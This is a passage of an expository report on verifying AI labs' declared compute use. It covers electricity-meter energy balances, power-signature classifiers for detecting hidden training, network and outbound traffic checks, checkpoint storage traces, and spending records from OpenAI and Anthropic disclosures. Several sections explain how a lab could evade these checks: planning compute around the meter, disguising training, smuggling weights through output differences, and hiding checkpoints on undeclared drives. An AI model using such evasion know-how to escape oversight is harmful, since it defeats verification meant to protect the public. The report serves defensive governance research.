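If the lab trains an undeclared model on 1,000 of the supposedly idle accelerators, each draws an extra 0.96 kW, and the meter reads 0.96 MW (5.3 percent) above the predicted power. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 2 percent (0.365 MW), the excess in one reading is about 2.6 standard deviations.

An excess this large is suspicious but not conclusive. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone will produce one about once in 230 readings. With a reading every 15 minutes, that means about three false alarms a week.

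A meter at the edge of the site would make the comparison harder. If cooling and losses add 20 percent on a cool day and 30 percent on a hot one, the difference is 1.8 MW, nearly twice the hidden run's draw in the halls. Baker and colleagues point out that the more equipment a meter covers, the more the inspector has to estimate and subtract. Metering smaller areas makes the comparison much easier. If the 1,000 accelerators had their own meter, the expected reading based on the log would be 0.24 MW, but the meter would read 1.2 MW, five times as much.

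### Random error and constant bias

As with plutonium balances, combining many readings reduces random error but not a bias, an error that is the same every time. With n independent readings, the typical error of the average is

√(σ²/n + B²)

where σ is the random error of one reading and B is the bias. If the 2 percent error in the example were entirely random, averaging one day's 96 readings would reduce it to about 0.2 percent, and the hidden run would stand out by about 26 standard deviations. The real improvement would be smaller, because successive readings cover many of the same jobs and so share some of their errors. If the 2 percent were entirely bias, a year of readings would be no better than one.

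A fairly small bias could hide the run. If the inspector's figure for the power draw of a busy accelerator is 69 watts (5.7 percent) too high, the prediction for 14,000 of them is 0.96 MW too high and matches the meter reading. The inspector should measure busy and idle power draw on the lab's own machines instead of accepting the lab's numbers.

Changes in the declared load can also reveal a bias. If only 7,000 accelerators are busy at night, the overestimate shrinks to 0.48 MW. The hidden run still adds 0.96 MW, so half of it now shows up in the residual.

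Idle power varies too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, at 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. The same 33-watt range across the example's 6,000 idle accelerators would total 0.2 MW, about a fifth of the hidden run's power.

### How well jobs predict power on real clusters

The 2 percent error is an assumption. Most of the evidence on predicting power use from jobs comes from scientific supercomputers, whose operators want to save energy or schedule work around a power limit.

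*Predicting System-level Power for a Hybrid Supercomputer* (2016) comes closest to the inspector's calculation. Its model calculates the whole system's power from the number and location of the processors each job uses, and the paper lists predicting anomalous behavior as a possible use. In *Power Consumption Modeling and Prediction in a Hybrid CPU-GPU-MIC Supercomputer*, Sîrbu and Babaoglu (2016) modeled the power of jobs on Eurora, a supercomputer at Italy's largest data center. They built a separate model for each user and got good predictions for more than 80 percent of users. An inspector would need acceptable predictions for the remaining users, because the residual includes their errors too.

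Newer studies cover machines that rely more on accelerators. On Marconi100, another Italian supercomputer, whole computing nodes had the most variable power draw and peaked above 2,000 watts, according to *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025). Relatively few high-power jobs used much of the energy. An inspector should therefore measure these jobs individually instead of applying one average to all jobs.

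*A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) combines Slurm's job records with monitoring data from the accelerators of Perlmutter, an American supercomputer. The jobs it studies all ran VASP, a program that simulates materials. Using monitoring data probably improves the power prediction, but an inspector who wants to test the job log has to predict power from the log alone. If the monitoring data include a run missing from the log, the prediction will include it too and match the meter.

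### How much work an energy total can hide

The example also assumes that every busy accelerator draws 1.2 kW, but the energy per calculation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that energy per calculation on the A100 varied by a factor of about 25 across the calculations they tested, and by a factor of two even at a single declared precision.

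An inspector who doesn't know these details has to accept a wide range of totals as honest. The lab could do its declared work cheaply and spend the remaining energy on something else. The limit is roughly

hidden work ≤ (range of energy for declared work + range of idle energy) / energy per hidden calculation

and the hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

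With only a power meter and a verified precision, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is calculated for the declared precision, and less precise calculations run faster. This 1.16 figure is a worst case that may not be achievable, but the researchers also compared runs with the same total energy and found that one could include extra work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

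The bound falls to 5.9 percent if inspectors can re-run the declared work, observe the chips' clock speed and make favorable assumptions about the hidden work and idle power. No deployable method yet exists for observing the clock speed, and if inspectors can't observe it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 100 percent. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the chips' own counters, not an outside meter, and do not extend the result to a whole data center. If the 5.9 percent bound applied to 20,000 accelerators, hidden work could occupy the equivalent of 1,180 of them, more than the hidden run in the example uses.

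An energy balance is therefore good at detecting an ordinary job that a lab leaves out of its log, but much weaker against a lab that plans its computing with the electricity meter in mind.

Baker and colleagues suggest a further check, which is whether the declared jobs needed all the accelerator-hours that the log assigns to them:

accelerator-hours needed = declared calculations / (peak calculations per hour × efficiency)

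Suppose a lab declares a training run of 10²⁴ calculations on chips that can each do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Training commonly reaches about 50 percent of that peak, so the run should need about 556,000 accelerator-hours. If the log shows a million, the lab has to explain the other 444,000. Inefficient software could be the reason, so the inspector would want to re-run part of the job.

### The right amount of power for the wrong job

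Comparing metered electricity with the use expected from job logs can reveal unreported computation, but it can't detect a job logged under a false purpose, because a job draws the same power whatever its label.

Researchers have therefore tried to identify jobs from how their power varies over seconds or fractions of a second. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early test on an MIT cluster, used 60-second samples from 3,430 labeled jobs to distinguish 26 types of neural network. Power was one of seven measurements, along with temperature and memory use. The best accuracy was 93 percent for samples from the middle of a job but only 83 percent for the first minute, perhaps because many programs begin by loading data in similar ways.

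These figures may be somewhat too high. The jobs produced more than 17,000 accelerator recordings, and if recordings of the same job were in both the training and test data, the test was easier than it should have been. All the labeled jobs were AI training, so the study also could not show whether training looks different from inference (running a finished model).

Two studies from 2026 tested that distinction. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements, including power, taken one second apart from the chips' own sensors. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine types of accelerator. The method misclassified about 3 percent of the other runs as training. At that rate, a log of 10,000 honest jobs with no training would produce about 300 false alarms. The operator's software reads these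 sensors, so an inspector could trust the results only if the hardware prevented tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, and their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in power when the system updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't include. All the recordings came from one accelerator, so the study did not test how well the method works on others.

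Deliberately disguising training made it harder to detect in several of these studies, though usually at a cost in speed or training efficiency.

### Comparing a job with recordings of honest work

An inspector who knows what work a lab has declared could check whether the power draw matches that work instead of using the general classifier. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with a small language model. The monitor was trained only on recordings of permitted activity, which was inference and idle time. It detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

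The result depended heavily on the reference recordings. The monitor used one set to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the threshold for how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When both sets lacked idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the machine was idle, which made the mistake obvious. When only the first set lacked it, idle readings in the second set looked unusual and raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

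Inspectors can catch this second failure by running some training themselves. When tested on known training samples, the working monitor flagged all of them, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. Inspectors also need to control the machines while they make the reference recordings, because undetected training in those recordings can keep the monitor from detecting training later, and this test may not reveal the problem.

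### A rhythm in a whole site's power

Putting a probe on each of 20,000 accelerators would be expensive. A meter for the whole site would be much cheaper, and it may show large training runs because thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an honest operator's site would have about three false alarms a day, so the researchers developed a way to combine results over many hours.

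The data were simulated. A single accelerator is a poor substitute for a real site because it never has to wait for others. On one A100, the rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Real sites may also have batteries that smooth the load for the grid. The inspector would then need a meter on the batteries or between them and the accelerators.

The method identifies training by its rhythm, but processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can produce a similar one, as can the chips' own power controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the computing patterns of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

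Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would often fail to identify restricted automated research, because it would label permitted and prohibited training runs the same way, and much of what research agents do is inference, just like customer service.

### Traffic between machines

The job log also implies how much data should have crossed the network. When copies of a model train together on different machines, they have to exchange updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, the updates amount to 20 GB. With a common method of exchange, each copy sends about twice that. At one step every ten seconds, each copy sends about 346 TB a day.

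If the switches recorded traffic on this scale between machines that the log lists as idle, the log is probably wrong, although moving files to new storage could also produce heavy traffic. If the switches recorded almost no traffic during a declared training run on hundreds of machines, the run may never have happened.

Traffic is less useful for small experiments, which can run on a single machine and send almost nothing to the others. It doesn't always identify training either, because companies also split very large finished models across machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using measurements from switches as well as chips to classify work. Looking at the data itself would reveal more than counting bytes, but proving from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only what its operator declared is an unsolved problem, according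 to Baker and colleagues.

### Traffic leaving the building

Outgoing traffic can expose some false labels in job logs that power data cannot, because a model that serves customers has to send them its answers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that a busy accelerator produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Sending each token separately, as many chatbots do, adds about 200 bytes of packaging per token. A thousand accelerators serving customers this way would send out about 400 MB a second.

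If the telecoms carrier recorded only a hundredth of that, the inspector should ask the lab to explain the difference. The lab might reply that it sends complete answers instead of one token at a time, which adds far less overhead data, or that its own staff used the model inside the building. The inspector can check both explanations against the software settings and customer accounts.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a much stronger check, which would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster:

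1. Devices on every outside connection calculate a fingerprint of the data passing through and send only the fingerprints to the inspector.
2. The lab keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random and asks for the matching data.
4. A secure facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same output, without showing the data to the inspector.

Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The inspector could check a random sample instead of every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

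The design still needs practical testing. It depends on monitoring the building to ensure there is no other connection, and on repeating AI computations precisely enough to recognize a false output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, small unexplained differences in the output of a 200,000-accelerator cluster could hide enough data to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

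More importantly, the devices would monitor only data that crosses the boundary. A hidden run whose results stay inside would produce no outgoing data to check. The output of automated research may also be very small, since a useful finding can fit in a few paragraphs.

### Whose meter to believe

The value of all these comparisons depends on who produced the measurements:

| Source | What it measures | Typical detail | Main weakness |
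|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's meters | Chips, racks or halls | Often every few seconds | The lab can edit the readings |
| Utility's meter | Electricity from the grid for the whole site | Often every 15 or 30 minutes | Includes cooling and misses on-site generation |
| Inspector's meter | The circuits the inspector chooses | As fine as the inspector needs | Provides no data from before its installation |
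| Satellite images and permits | The site's probable capacity | Changes over months | Cannot show what the machines are doing |

The lab's meter readings are more useful when checked against the utility's. If the lab removes 0.96 MW from the readings for one hall, its figures for halls, cooling and losses will no longer add up to the utility's total. This check works best if the lab has also metered its cooling, since otherwise it can blame the difference on the weather's effect on cooling. The utility's readings are too slow to detect the rhythm of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that this requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, or 1,800 for every one from a quarter-hourly meter, and averages over no more than half a second.

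An inspector's own meter avoids most of these problems. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters might cover a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely could require thousands of separate devices and servers redesigned to fit them. To protect the lab's secrets, inspectors could read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its instruments. The owner could also take apart a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions.

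Outsiders can estimate a data center's power without the lab's cooperation. The research group Epoch AI does this for large data centers using satellite images and permits. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Permits may list backup generators or the size of a grid connection.

These estimates can test the declared size of the site, but they would not reveal the 0.96 MW run, because the building would look the same with or without it. At 1.2 kW each, the 20,000 declared accelerators need at most 24 MW. If the lab has installed enough cooling for 60 MW, it may be planning to expand, or it may have more accelerators than it declared. An inspector can find out which by counting them on site.

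## Llama 3 405B: the storage a large training run leaves behind

Training a large model also fills disks with files. Unlike past electricity use, these files may still be there when an inspector arrives, and deleting them leaves traces. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an older run in enough detail to work out how much storage such a run needs.

### Meta's run

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" gives reliability figures for 54 days of the run. The whole run must have taken at least 67 days, judging by the reported amount of computation and the speed of the GPUs.

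In those 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta confirmed or suspected hardware faults in roughly 78 percent of them. A single faulty accelerator can force the whole job to restart, so Meta regularly saved checkpoints. Its storage system held 240 petabytes (240,000 terabytes) on 7,500 servers and could transfer 2 terabytes a second continuously.

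### What a checkpoint contains

To resume training, a lab needs more than the model's parameters, or weights. Most large runs use an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps three further numbers for each parameter: a more precise copy of it, a running average of its recent corrections and a running average of their squares. Each takes four bytes, and the weight itself takes two. *TierCheck* (2026) therefore counts 14 bytes per parameter, and *LLMTailor* (2026) similarly puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the two-byte model. For Llama 3 405B this gives

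weights alone: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

full checkpoint: 405 billion × 14 bytes = 5.67 TB

Some software leaves out the two-byte weights because it can recreate them from the precise copy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes such a checkpoint, with 12 bytes per parameter. The published sizes for two other runs fall within the same range. One run produced the small Tamil-language model described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), and the other produced Solar Open, which was trained on Lablup's 504-accelerator cluster in late 2025.

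| Model | Parameters | Checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agaram | 2.5 billion | About 33 GB | About 13 |
| Solar Open | 102 billion | 1,295 GB | 12.7 |
| Olmo-core example | 166.7 billion | 2,001 GB | 12.0 |

A lab can also compress its checkpoints. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the weights 16-fold and the optimizer's numbers by half, which would reduce Llama's 5.67 TB checkpoint to about 2.5 TB. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of a model's layers in each checkpoint. An examiner therefore needs the lab's checkpoint settings to predict how large its checkpoints should be.

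### Why labs delete most checkpoints

Meta's paper doesn't give the interval between checkpoints. If Meta had saved one every hour and kept them all, 54 days would have produced

54 × 24 × 5.67 TB ≈ 7.3 PB

Meta probably saved checkpoints more than once an hour. It reports that over 90 percent of the time went into useful training, so interruptions took up at most about 130 of the 1,296 hours. With hourly checkpoints, each unexpected stop would have lost half an hour of work on average, or about 210 hours over 419 stops. Even if every restart was instant, the interval must have averaged less than about 37 minutes. An examiner can test a lab's declared checkpoint interval with the same calculation.

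Storing 7.3 PB would have used only 3 percent of Meta's capacity, but it would have filled the Solar Open cluster's storage more than three times. Even with enough room, labs have little reason to keep every checkpoint, since restarting normally requires only the latest one. *RetainZ* (Chu and Yang, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to keep the last few checkpoints and a small number of milestones. A lab that keeps the last three can delete checkpoint 17 once it has saved checkpoint 20.

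*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on openly released models from a university in Abu Dhabi, shows how much data this rule removes. The largest model has 379 billion parameters. Over 450,000 steps of pre-training, its developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or about 1,800 in total, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps, or about 90. At 14 bytes per parameter, the saved checkpoints would total about 9.6 PB and the kept ones about 0.5 PB. An inspector therefore has no reason to suspect a cover-up just because 95 percent of a run's checkpoints are missing.

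### What deletion leaves behind

The most useful trace is a history of how full the storage was. In *BatchWeave* (2026), a small store of training data grew steadily to 37 GB when the software deleted nothing, but peaked at 10.5 GB in an otherwise identical run where it removed old data after each checkpoint. A lab that kept Llama's three latest checkpoints would see its storage use rise and fall by 5.67 TB at a time, with a lasting increase at each milestone. If the lab deleted everything at the end, the totals from before and after the run could be identical, so the inspector needs frequent readings taken during it.

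Write counts do not fall when someone deletes a file. According to Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG structure (nvme.h)*, modern flash drives count the data and write commands they have received over their lifetime, and switching them off doesn't reset the count. An examiner can then calculate

data deleted or overwritten = data written − growth in data stored

Solar Open's 523 checkpoints came to about 677 TB, but the cluster's storage grew by only about 513 TB, from 450 to 963 TB. The operators must have deleted or overwritten at least 164 TB, unless the storage system compressed the files. Drive counters show only the total data written over a drive's lifetime, so an inspector needs an earlier reading for comparison. The inspector also has to allow for the extra data that storage systems write to protect against disk failures.

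Drive wear is a much weaker trace. Writing 7.3 PB evenly across Meta's 240 PB would overwrite only 3 percent of the storage once. If a drive can withstand a full overwrite every day for five years, those writes would use about 0.002 percent of its life, far less than the 1 percent steps in which drives report wear. Checkpoints stored elsewhere would also add no wear to the flash drives. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the developers of the Apertus model sent their checkpoints to hard disks.

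If the lab rents storage, the provider's invoices may include charges for files that have since been deleted. Providers usually charge based on how much data is stored and for how long, so a 5.67 TB checkpoint kept for one day adds about 0.19 TB to that month's average. One such checkpoint would be hard to notice on an invoice, but a hundred would be easy to notice.

An unusual deletion may also leave correspondence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a US judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about deleting data from LibGen, a pirate library. According to LegalReader, OpenAI deleted the two book datasets in 2022, a year before anyone sued it over copyright, and attributed this to "non-use". OpenAI also said these were the only training datasets it had ever deleted. The deletion may have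 been innocent, but a lab has more to explain when it deletes only two of its training datasets than when it routinely deletes old checkpoints.

### Growth without a declared job

Suppose a lab's storage grows by 170 TB in ten days, in 30 equal steps eight hours apart, while the job log lists only customer service. Each step is about 5.67 TB. At 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, that suggests a model with 405 to 473 billion parameters.

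The lab may have an innocent explanation. If it moved files from another store, that store should have shrunk by the same amount. It may have downloaded a dataset, but text takes up little space compared with checkpoints. All the training data released with K2-Horizon comes to 21.6 TB, about as much as four full checkpoints of its largest model. Video could take up far more space, but it probably wouldn't arrive in equal steps every eight hours.

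If the lab deletes old checkpoints during training, the examiner can look for bursts of writing instead of growth in stored data. Lablup detected the 523 Solar Open checkpoints by searching 55 days of monitoring data for moments when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB a second. Each save took roughly 18 to 32 seconds, during which accelerator use dipped. The usual interval between saves was 2.2 hours in the first phase of training, 3.3 hours in the second and 1.4 hours in the third. Lablup also matched the bursts against separate records of 23 runs that had ended abnormally, to calculate how much work each run had lost. An examiner could use the same comparison to look for bursts that don't belong to any declared run.

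A lab could avoid the bursts by never saving checkpoints, but its training run would be very unlikely to finish. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 1,000 accelerators would stop unexpectedly about every two days. If failures are independent, its chance of running for 30 days without a stop would be less than one in a million. Sending the checkpoints to undeclared drives would be more practical. The inspector would then have to find the drives or the network traffic to them.

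### A declared job without files

An examiner can also start from the job log and look for the files that each large run should have produced. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) notes that one checkpoint of a large model can consist of hundreds to thousands of files. Routine deletion would explain why most checkpoints are missing, but it would hardly explain why a lab had kept neither the final weights nor any milestone checkpoint from a month of training.

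The surviving files may not cover every hour of the job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 accelerators in which only 77 percent of the time went into steps that were kept. Failures and restarts took some of the rest, and the cluster did other work for 1.7 days. K2-Horizon's developers also went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times while pre-training their largest model, once discarding 4,217 steps. A genuine log of a run this long will usually contain some abandoned work, which a forger might leave out.

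File size alone is weak evidence, since a lab could fill 5.67 TB with random numbers. The inspector should load some checkpoints and test whether the model improves from one to the next. The inspector may also be able to check the final weights. Meta averaged several late checkpoints to produce its final pre-trained model, and K2-Horizon's developers averaged four before the next stage of training. A lab that declares it averaged checkpoints should be able to produce them, and the inspector can repeat the averaging and compare the results.

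The strongest test is again to re-run part of the declared work, from one checkpoint to the next. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes such reruns among its verification methods. The compute needed depends on which checkpoints the lab has kept. Repeating the 5,000 steps between two K2-Horizon milestones would take about 1.1 percent of the compute for the whole pre-training run, while repeating the 250 steps between consecutive checkpoints would take 0.06 percent. An agreement could therefore require labs to keep a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints, chosen by the inspectors.

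### Backups, replicas and archives

Backups can preserve what someone has tried to erase. In November 1986, as the Iran-Contra scandal broke, the White House officials Oliver North and John Poindexter deleted more than 5,000 e-mail notes. According to the National Security Archive's *White House E-Mail*, staff at the White House Communications Agency ordered the month's backup tapes saved on November 28, instead of recycling them as usual. Investigators used the tapes to reconstruct events, and they could identify the deleted notes by comparing copies from different dates.

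The tapes survived because another office controlled them and acted within days. The White House later acknowledged that it had recycled its e-mail backup tapes before October 2003, according to History News Network's *White House reused e-mail tapes*, so some messages may be lost for good. An inspector should therefore first ask everyone holding backups to stop recycling them.

The types of copy differ in who can destroy them and how long they normally last:

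| Copy | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | The lab's storage administrators | Until someone deletes the original, plus a few seconds |
| Snapshot | The lab's storage administrators | Days or weeks |
| Backup | A separate administrator or an outside firm | Weeks or months |
| Cloud copy | The cloud company, under the lab's account | Until the lab deletes it or stops paying |
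| Off-site archive | An outside storage firm | Often years |

K2-Horizon's developers regularly copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Amazon's records of such uploads are good outside evidence even if the lab later deletes the files. When a lab rents its machines, the copies may be all that remains. Agaram's developers copied checkpoints off their rented server about every two hours, and the server was gone within three minutes after the last copy arrived.

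The storage vendor may also have usage data. On the Solar Open cluster, the vendor VAST Data and four other organizations shared one monitoring system. An inspector would have more people to ask, but they would not be five independent sources because they all used the same system.

Labs probably don't back up most of their checkpoints, because of their size. They are more likely to back up code, messages and logs, which take up very little space.

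### Small files from fine-tuning and automated research

Storage growth is a good test for large pre-training runs but a poor one for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model. A common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns, the adapter has r × (m + n) weights, where r is small, such as 16. In Llama 3 405B, a table of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million weights, but its adapter would have about 524,000 with r = 16. Adapters for all the tables in the model's layers would take up about 1.2 GB, compared with 810 GB for the model.

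Published examples are similarly small. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) reports saved files of 0.4 to 1.0 GB for a 16.8 GB model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to 91 percent accuracy on a set of school math problems by adjusting 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too small to show up on any capacity graph.

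Automated research may leave mostly code and transcripts, because an agent that runs short experiments can keep the edited script and the score without saving the trained model. These are rough sizes, assuming four bytes of text per token and agents that each write 100 tokens a second without stopping:

| What the lab keeps | Rough size |
|---|---|
| One full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B | 5.67 TB |
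| One full checkpoint from each of 300 experiments on 1-billion-parameter models | 4.2 TB |
| Transcripts of 1,000 agents for 30 days | 1 TB |
| Transcript of one agent for 30 days | 1 GB |
| 1,000 versions of a 30-kilobyte training script | 30 MB |

A thousand agents could thus work for a month and leave less than a fifth as much data as one large checkpoint, which ordinary growth in a lab's storage would easily hide. To find restricted automated research, an inspector has to read the files instead of adding up their sizes. Code repositories normally keep earlier versions and may well be in a nightly backup. Transcripts are easier to lose, because a lab can delete a terabyte of them without visibly changing its storage total. An agreement should therefore require labs to keep them.

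## Purchases, cloud bills and payroll against declared research

Even if a lab deletes its research agents' transcripts, its finance department still has records of spending on the machines that ran the agents. The lab's suppliers, banks and tax authorities have their own records. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed enough about their spending to give an idea of how an inspector could use such records.

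### What OpenAI's researchers use

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If 1,000 people each used that much for 20 working days, the total would be

1,000 × 20 × $2,400 = $48 million a month

The true figure for 1,000 such researchers is probably higher. A median is the usage of the person in the middle, and it doesn't change however much the heaviest users consume. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median in mid-August at over $600 a day and the 90th percentile at over $7,000. Even if the lower half of the researchers had used nothing, the mean would have been at least

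0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940

which is more than one and a half times the median. By November the top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If 100 of the 1,000 people used that much and the other 900 used $2,400, the median would still be $2,400, but the monthly total would be $89 million.

Neither total would appear on an invoice, because OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's own models on machines the company already owns or rents. The accounts would instead contain rent, electricity and depreciation for the accelerators, mixed with the cost of serving customers. The real cost is probably well below $48 million, since the list prices customers pay normally include a profit. A lab that bought the same tokens from a competitor would get an invoice, and the competitor would have usage records.

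OpenAI must have metered internal use to calculate a median, so an inspector could ask for the figures for each user. The company has also sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Few other records at a lab show as much about what the work was for. But the lab controls these records, and OpenAI warns that its figures cover most but not all usage and that it counts managers and infrastructure builders as researchers.

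Total spending is a poor guide to whether a lab has stopped a particular project. On August 7 OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the accelerators allocated to models of that class in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, which would be hard to notice on a monthly bill. A lab that moved accelerators from permitted work to an undeclared run could keep its bill just as steady.

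### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic had to disclose much more because it was about to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in November. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the first amendment put Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These are future obligations, some of them many years away, so the total is weak evidence of how much computing Anthropic has already done.

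Other figures are easier to use. The ones below come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*:

| Disclosure | What an inspector could compare it with | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion of computing and infrastructure cost in the third quarter | Every supplier's charges for the same three months | Accounting costs and bills can fall in different periods |
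| Contract minimums for three cloud providers: Microsoft $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion, Google $121.3 billion | Each provider's record of capacity delivered and used | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | SpaceXAI's delivery dates and usage records | Either company can cancel during 2027 |

The split between research and customer service would be especially useful to compare across records. If a lab's job log assigned 80 percent of its accelerator-hours to customers while its accounts charged 60 percent of its computing cost to research, the lab would have to explain the difference. Its tax return may be another check, because the US research tax credit can cover rented computing. If the lab claimed the credit for machines it had told inspectors were serving customers, one of the two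 statements would be false.

Published accounts of the prospectus already contain a discrepancy of this kind. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research in the first half of 2026, plus $2.4 billion for serving customers. Zinner puts all computing and infrastructure at 55 percent of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion, which is less than Kahn's figure for research alone. Perhaps the $9.7 billion includes other research expenses, such as salaries. An inspector would find many such differences, and most would probably result from differing definitions.

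One hidden run would also be far too small to notice in company totals. At an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the million-hour prohibited run in the earlier examples would cost $2.5 million, about 0.025 percent of Anthropic's computing cost for the third quarter. The prospectus is more useful for identifying companies to question.

Even that list is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. Of 18 relationships, only four were named on both sides. Akamai, which runs a cloud business, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. The omission isn't a sign of concealment, because the commitment is only about 1.3 percent of Anthropic's total commitments. One year of it equals 39 percent of Akamai's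 annual revenue, so it matters much more to Akamai's investors. Still, an inspector who wrote only to the suppliers the lab named would have missed it.

Some suppliers leave out the customer's name. Alphabet refers to "a private company" and SpaceX to "Customer B" in its quarterly report, so an inspector would need the power to ask who these customers are. Suppliers' disclosures matter even more for OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). This market-news tally puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion.

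### Matching accelerators bought, installed and powered

Before a company pays a supplier, its accounts department normally compares three documents. The purchase order records what the company asked for, the receiving report records what arrived, and the invoice lists what the supplier wants to be paid for. If the order and the invoice are for 1,000 servers but the warehouse counted 900, the company holds back part of the payment. Auditors call this a three-way match and repeat it for a sample of past payments. The comparison works because the purchasing department, the warehouse and the supplier each produce one of the documents, whereas an employee who could write all three could pay a supplier that doesn't exist.

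The inspector can compare the number of accelerators an AI lab bought, the number installed at its declared sites, and the number its power or hosting bills could support. Hosting contracts, under which the lab rents space and power in another company's data center, often charge for reserved power. The inspector can convert that power into a number of accelerators. At 1.2 kW per accelerator, a contract for 28.8 MW could support 24,000.

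| Bought | Installed at declared sites | Supported by power or hosting bills | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 are in storage, scrapped, resold or running where someone else pays |
| 24,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 are running at an undeclared site, or the lab has reserved power for machines it hasn't installed |
| 20,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | The lab leased or borrowed 4,000, or bought them through another company |
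| 24,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 are switched off, or the site generates some of its own power |

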